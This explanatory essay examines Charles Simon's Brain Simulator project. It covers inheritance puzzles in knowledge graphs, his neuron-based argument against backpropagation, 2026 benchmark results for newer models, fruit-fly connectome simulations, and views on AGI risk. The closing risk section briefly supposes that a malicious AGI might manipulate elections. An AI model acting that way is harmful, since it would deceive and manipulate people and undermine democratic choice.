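Semantic networks, which represent concepts as nodes and relations as labeled links, date from the 1960s. In 1975 Marvin Minsky proposed frames, data structures for typical objects and situations, with default values that more specific information can replace. This led to work on nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning as a Temporal Activity* (2014) traces one of the field's standard puzzles, Opus the penguin, to a 1984 work by David Touretzky. Simon's favorite example of an exception, the bird that can't fly, was therefore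 already standard in the field decades before Brain Simulator III.

Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to give computers common sense, is closer still in ambition. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Douglas Lenat* introduces the project as still working on the problem almost 40 years later. Concepts in OpenCyc, a public version, inherit from one another, and its vocabulary includes higher-order predicates, according to Northwestern University's *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology*. So making statements about relations is not new either. The basic format is also standard outside research on common sense. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* defines knowledge graphs as nodes for entities and labeled arcs for their properties and relationships, and calls them the most common form of knowledge base.

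Earlier researchers also identified where inheritance gets difficult. In 1986 Touretzky published a mathematical theory of inheritance with exceptions, including the case where a node has several parents. According to *Disjunctive Logic Programs with Inheritance*, he required a system to cope with redundant statements and to avoid unjustified choices when the facts are ambiguous.

Redundant links can make a simple search ambiguous. Suppose an agent creates the class "three-legged dog" under dog, moves the attribute "3 legs" to it and puts Tripper in it, but leaves the old link from Tripper to dog in place. Both classes are now one step away from Tripper, so a program that picks the nearest class can't determine whether Tripper has three legs or four. The usual solution is to prefer the more specific class, whatever the number of steps, and *Defeasible inheritance systems and reactive diagrams*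 (2008) uses this rule to explain why penguins don't inherit flight from birds. Agents that keep creating subclasses would need either this rule or a reliable way to remove old links.

Ambiguity is harder to resolve, because neither class is more specific than the other. The standard example is the Nixon diamond. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Touretzky held that a good system should draw no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist, and the 2008 paper likewise lets the two paths cancel out. A system can also rank the defaults and apply the stronger one. OpenCyc has separate contexts, called microtheories, in which incompatible views can coexist. Some 20 years after inheritance networks appeared, *Remarks on Inheritance Systems* still found no satisfying account of what the networks mean.

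The documentation gives no rule for how the UKS handles a case like Nixon's, where two parent classes disagree, although the Future AI Society lists "nebulous and/or conflicting information" among the things Brain Simulator III can handle and makes a similar claim for its successor. The program might use the confidence weights and pick the stronger link, which would amount to ranking the defaults. It might also return whichever class it reaches first, in which case the answer could depend on the order in which someone entered the facts. Anyone with a copy of the program could test this by entering four links.

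An undocumented rule matters more here than it would in a modest hobby project, because Simon claims that his project will leapfrog the field. To support the claim about efficiency, he would have to load the same facts into the UKS and an older inheritance system and compare their storage, speed and answers. He has published no such comparison. The project's combination of a single store for sight, sound, language and action with agents that keep reorganizing the graph may be more distinctive.

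The condition on when Fido plays is a symbolic rule, and so is the inheritance of four legs. Simon doesn't present the project as a revival of symbolic AI, though, at least not in the video, where symbolic logic is on the list of techniques that neurons cannot directly implement.

### Language models and handwritten digits

A graph of common sense also needs an enormous number of facts, and Cyc's builders entered many of theirs by hand. The developers on Simon's project hope to get them from large language models. According to *Knowledge Graphs For Understanding*, they were working in 2025 on using these models to translate everyday English into UKS statements and queries. The models could also generate hundreds of facts about any concept, in a form that can be added directly to the graph.

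Having a language model fill the graph would save a great deal of typing, but inheritance would spread its mistakes, since a false statement about dogs affects all 1,000 of them and not just Fido. BrainSimY, an independent fork by Yousifus, is meant to check a language model's answers against the graph. If a language model also supplied the graph's facts, the check could repeat the model's errors, so the facts would need to be verified another way.

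The vision work started with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The eventual goal is to turn a photo of a cat on a chair into links recording that this is a cat, the cat is on the chair, and the chair is furniture. The program could then answer questions about the picture as it does about Fido. Digit images are much simpler, since each shows a single digit and no relations between objects. They do test the idea of recognizing a shape by its strokes and how they fit together, which Simon had already tried with letters.

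The developers have published no measured results for either interface. Useful figures for the language models would include the share of generated facts that are true and the share of English questions that the program translates correctly. MNIST results would be even easier to report, because the dataset has a fixed test set on which ordinary neural networks have long scored above 99%.

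## Simon's argument for copying the brain, and the objections

Simon has spread his reasons for building these programs over several articles and interviews. Put together, they make an argument in four steps:

1. The brain is the only working general intelligence, so it is the best model for an artificial one.
2. The methods of machine learning cannot run in biological neurons.
3. Today's AI therefore cannot grow into AGI without a different foundation.
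4. Simulating neurons narrows the search for that foundation, because it rules out designs that a brain couldn't use.

### The brain as the only working example

In KDnuggets' *Machine Learning Is Not Like Your Brain Part One*, Simon argues that AI researchers should study the brain because it "already implements general intelligence". A child can learn from a few unlabeled experiences, while a machine-learning system may need thousands of labeled samples.

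He also argues that the design for general intelligence might be small. In INFORMS's *If It Only Had a Brain* (2023), he puts the whole human genome at about 750 megabytes. If only 1% of it defines the neocortex, the design might fit into 7.5 megabytes. A research team could write a program of that length in a few years, he says, but nobody knows what to write.

This is a fair reason to think that a compact design exists, but a short program can still be very hard to find. The comparison with today's AI is also uneven, because the code that defines and trains a language model is small too. The gigabytes are in the weights, which come from training on data, much as a brain's adult synapses come partly from experience.

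Designs unlike the brain may also work. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, the neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris describes AI research as "discovering new routes to intelligence" instead of re-creating biology. Backpropagation, which made deep networks practical, did not come directly from neuroscience. Srikanth Ramaswamy, another neuroscientist in the article, is closer to Simon and thinks biological detail would help artificial networks reason. In preliminary work, his team found that networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates.

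A single working example also doesn't show which of its features matter. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a workshop report on neuroscience and AI, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) point out that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and hypothesize that general intelligence requires a body. They reason as Simon does, but from bodies rather than neurons. People have neurons, bodies and long childhoods, and any of these could be essential or incidental to their intelligence.

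### What neurons cannot do

Simon uses most of his numbers in the second step. He starts from a neuron's top firing rate of about 250 spikes a second, or one every 4 milliseconds. If a neuron needs ten spikes to signal a value, each value takes 40 milliseconds, and crossing ten layers takes 400. Since people react to sights and sounds in a fraction of a second, Simon concludes that the brain must have fewer than ten stages of processing.

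Simon thinks this slowness also rules out learning from training sets as large as machine learning's. At one image a second, a person would need 1,000 minutes, or more than 16 hours, to view MNIST's 60,000 training images once. Simon suggests that people could learn the ten digits in about ten minutes. But an adult who learns ten new symbols that fast has had years of practice at seeing, whereas the network starts untrained. Infants also spend more than 16 hours awake in under two days, so they have time to see that many images. Simon's argument is stronger on labels, because nobody tells an infant what each image shows.

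Simon puts the limit on a neuron's precision at between 10 and 100 values, too few for backpropagation, which relies on small, smooth changes. In 40 milliseconds, a neuron can send zero to ten spikes, which gives 11 possible values. To distinguish about 100 values, it needs 400 milliseconds. Encoding a value in the gap between two spikes is faster. A gap of 4 milliseconds could mean 10, 5 milliseconds could mean 9, and so on. But noise blurs any finer division, and Simon says a neuron can produce a particular gap only if it receives one.

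Simon anticipates the reply that a group of neurons could represent a value together. In his KDnuggets article on precision, he considers representing the value by the number of active neurons. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 points, each with 1,000 possible colors, would then need a billion neurons, but he counts only 140 million in the human visual cortex.

That total depends on an especially wasteful code, since combinations of neurons can represent far more values than a simple count. Three neurons with 11 levels each have 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 combinations, so three million neurons could represent the same image. The eye does something similar with three types of cone cell, each sensitive to a broad range of colors. Machine learning can also work with less precision than Simon assumes. Engineers routinely store the weights of trained networks at 16 levels each, with little loss of accuracy.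 His objection is stronger for training, which usually needs finer steps.

A perceptron adds its inputs, but Simon argues on KDnuggets that a neuron can't. In his example, two neurons connect to a third through synapses of weight 1. Within 40 milliseconds, one fires six times and the other once, so the third should fire seven times. But each of the six spikes starts a 4-millisecond refractory period in the third neuron, during which it doesn't respond to input. These periods cover 24 of the 40 milliseconds, so the extra spike has a 60% chance of having no effect. If the six spikes are evenly spaced and the extra one does get through, the third neuron fires early and then misses the next regular spike. Either way, it fires six times instead of seven. Simon concedes that small sums come out reasonably well over 400 milliseconds, which he considers too slow to be useful.

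A group of neurons can do this addition in a single step, even under Simon's rules. Suppose ten neurons represent each number, so that six fire in one group and one fires in the other. All of them connect to ten target neurons. Every synapse onto the first target has a weight of 1, every synapse onto the second has a weight of 1/2, and so on down to 1/10 for the tenth. Seven simultaneous spikes bring target number k to a charge of

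7 × 1/k = 7/k,

which reaches the threshold of 1 for targets 1 to 7 and falls short for the other three. Seven neurons fire, so 6 + 1 = 7.

This circuit uses ten neurons per number, and it works only if the spikes arrive together, leftover charge leaks away before the next sum, and some weights are accurate to about 10%. Brains may well not add this way. But the circuit shows that Simon's result, which he states as a limit on neurons in general, applies only to one neuron counting spikes over time.

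In KDnuggets' *Machine Learning Is Not Like Your Brain Part 6*, Simon calls setting a synapse's weight an even greater problem. As far as he knows, a synapse changes only when the two neurons it joins fire close together. If each such pair of spikes shifts the weight by 1/256, setting it to one of 256 levels can take 256 pairs, or about a second. The brain would need extra neurons to deliver exactly the right number of pairs. It also couldn't read the weight before setting it, and using the synapse later would change the weight again.

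Simon therefore treats synapses as nearly binary. If neurons fire in bursts of five, any weight above 0.2 makes the target fire and any weight below it doesn't. The exact weight then matters only for how easily the brain forgets that item.

The one-second figure is a poor test of backpropagation, which adjusts weights by small amounts and does not need to set a synapse to a chosen value all at once. It is much harder to explain how a synapse deep in the brain could receive the right adjustment. Simon compares backpropagation to a little man on the sidelines who dictates every weight, and he sees nothing in the brain that could do this.

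Researchers have proposed substitutes that do without the little man. In feedback alignment, fixed random connections carry the error back through the network, and the forward weights gradually adapt until those random signals become useful. In three-factor learning, each synapse keeps a brief trace of recent activity, and a chemical signal broadcast to many synapses determines whether that trace strengthens or weakens the connection. Neuromodulators could provide this signal in the brain. According to Quanta Magazine, they spread widely and help the brain adapt over seconds to minutes. Researchers do not yet know whether brains learn by either method.

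Backpropagation also works on simulated spiking neurons. A spike is all-or-nothing, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on the output and occasionally adds or removes a whole spike. Training programs commonly get around this by replacing the jump with a smooth curve when they calculate the weight changes. *A Differentiable Brain Simulator Bridging Brain Simulation and Brain-Inspired Computing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents BrainPy, which can train detailed spiking networks this way, and lists six other libraries that combine spiking neurons with deep-learning software. BrainPy also trains networks whose signals loop back to earlier neurons, although Simon had written on KDnuggets that such loops make backpropagation break down.

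Simon had already dismissed much of the work on brain-inspired chips because it still relied on backpropagation and precise weights. He has a point about the spiking networks too, since in BrainPy an ordinary computer calculates the weight changes and the simulated neurons only receive them. Spiking neurons can evidently run the solutions that machine learning finds, but it is much less certain that a brain could find them by the same method.

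Brains and AI resemble each other more than Simon suggests when he says that they share only things called neurons and things called synapses. Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?* reports on work by researchers at EPFL, MIT and Georgia Tech, who revisited earlier findings that activity in language models correlates strongly with activity in the brain's language network. But the correlation is weak evidence that models and brains work alike, because two quite different mechanisms could produce it if both respond to the same features of a sentence.

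### From neurons to the limits of today's AI

Even if Simon were right about everything neurons cannot do, that would not show that today's AI cannot become AGI. The limits he describes, such as the refractory period, apply to cells and not to computers. His argument also needs the premise that general intelligence requires methods neurons can carry out. His own program doesn't meet that requirement, since its modules do much of their processing in ordinary code.

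Simon therefore needs other arguments against language models. He said in 2020 that GPT-3 had remarkable abilities but no understanding. In the 2023 INFORMS article, he argued more fully that ChatGPT manipulates symbols without knowing what they mean, because its words exist only in the context of other words. He wrote that to become an AGI, a system would need several senses, a mental model of its surroundings, a perception of time, and enough imagination to compare possible actions. He called extending a text-based system in this way "a daunting prospect" and preferred to start with a data structure for all these kinds of information and add language later.

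He accepted that many of the shortcomings could be overcome. But in an article announced in TechTalks' *Why ChatGPT might slow down AGI*, he argued that ChatGPT could delay AGI despite its achievements.

The results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with even the milder position. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a successor to the models Simon was judging, with tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, requires a system to explore an unfamiliar environment without written instructions, work out the goal and how the environment behaves, and plan its actions. These are close to the abilities Simon found missing.

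Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96% of the levels, it took fewer actions than the median human baseline. That weakens the claim that such systems need thousands of examples for every new task, although Astra had already trained on far more text than any child hears. The difference between the two scores also suggests that memory matters a lot. Before Astra's release, Fellous and colleagues wrote that language models have no long-term memory of their own and that attempts to add continual learning damage what the models learned earlier.

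Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. The AGI Society credits the proof to the internal model and notes that it was still subject to independent scrutiny.

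None of this establishes that Astra is an AGI. According to the AGI Society, there is no generally accepted test, and nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the abilities that researchers have proposed. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof. Success on a screen also doesn't show that a system could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Fellous and colleagues would expect the lack of a body to matter. Still, the methods that Simon thinks neurons can't carry out have taken AI much further than you would expect from his argument.

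Simon could reply that high scores don't amount to understanding. But in a 2021 interview with AI Time Journal, he described understanding in fairly practical terms. He said an AGI would be able to explain its input and its actions, and a speech system that understood would ask about words it had misheard. Current language models can do both, though their explanations don't always reflect how they reached an answer. If Simon now means something that no behavior could demonstrate, then neither better scores nor a demonstration of Brain Simulator could prove understanding.

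His prediction about the debate over AGI's arrival has held up better. In 2023 he expected that once credible experts began to say AGI had arrived, people would go on disputing it for perhaps a decade. In September 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. According to the AGI Society, neither defined the term.

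Simon seems not to have published an assessment of these newer models. In the project's most recent statement, a page for Brain Simulator Thought, the Future AI Society says that the program models meaning and common sense "rather than pattern matching alone". It describes conventional AI as unable to represent meaning well enough for common sense but doesn't mention language models by name.

### Using neurons to narrow the search

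A weaker version of Simon's case survives these objections. Even if other routes to AGI exist, simulating neurons might help researchers find one of them sooner. Simon's experiments led him to reject precise weights and instead represent information by which synapses exist, and his graph followed from that. He also told AI Time Journal that the brain has only a few basic functions, which it applies to many problems. On that view, a mechanism that works for both mazes and pushing objects is a better candidate than one that works only for mazes.

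According to Quanta Magazine, an artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of one biological neuron. Simon's simulated neurons just add up charge and fire. If they fail at a task, the cause may be something he left out, so the failure doesn't prove that real neurons can't do it. Even a successful simulation shows only what neurons could do. Many different circuits can hold a bit or compare two rates, and only measurements of real brains can show which one brains use.

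Fruit-fly researchers have begun to work from such measurements. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a secondhand account, describes a simulation that the company Eon Systems made public in March 2026. It uses a map of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million synapses, and works in a loop:

1. A simulated body sends sensory signals to the neurons.
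2. Activity spreads through the mapped connections. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and machine-learning predictions supply which neurons excite others and which inhibit them.
3. The resulting motor commands move the body, which changes what it senses next.

The simulated fly walked, groomed itself and searched for food. Eon reported 91% behavior accuracy without having trained the network on fly behavior.

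This is encouraging for part of Simon's approach, because Eon used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, nearly the same simple model as his. But Eon took its wiring from a real brain, while Simon bases his circuits on his own ideas about what might work. The simulation also suggests a way around his binary synapses. If ten all-or-nothing synapses join the same two neurons, the connection can have 11 strengths, depending on how many of them are active.

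The 91% covers only a few behaviors. Nobody had scanned the fly's body, so the team could not trace the motor neurons and had to infer which brain activity should produce which movement. The software that connects the brain to the body may therefore account for some of the walking. Most importantly for AGI, the simulated fly cannot learn or form a memory because its synapses never change, whereas those in Simon's program strengthen with use.

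A larger map, published in September 2026 by a team from Google Research, HHMI Janelia and Cambridge, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. It has 166,700 neurons and 124.2 million synaptic connections, but the team had proofread the neurons at both ends of only 40.1% of those connections. Hobbyists were soon using the map to steer characters in Minecraft and Doom. Even a better map doesn't include the rules for learning. Proofreading this one took an estimated 44 person-years, and at the same rate per neuron, a human brain of 86 billion neurons would take about 23 million. Automation should greatly reduce that, but for now anyone modeling human thought in neurons has to guess at most of the wiring, as Simon does.

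### Risk

Simon expects AGI to be largely benign, mainly because it would not share the drives behind most human behavior. In the 2020 interview with AI Time Journal, he said that food, shelter, human interaction and sex would mean nothing to an AGI unless someone programmed it to impersonate a person. He thought a malicious AGI would be more likely to manipulate elections than fight a war, and that the outcome depends on the goals people set and how they handle the next few decades. In *My AGI safety research* (2026), Steven Byrnes also expects brain-like AGI but treats it as a serious danger. He thinks human intelligence comes from a fairly uniform learning algorithm centered on the cortex, different from language models and more powerful. In the 2025 *My AGI safety research*, he expects somebody eventually to reverse-engineer or reinvent this algorithm, leading to AGI and then superintelligence.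 Byrnes has studied how compassion and the urge to follow norms might work in the brain, but found it much harder to turn that knowledge into a method for making AGI safe. An AGI without human drives would also lack compassion and the urge to follow norms, which makes Simon's reason for optimism look incomplete.
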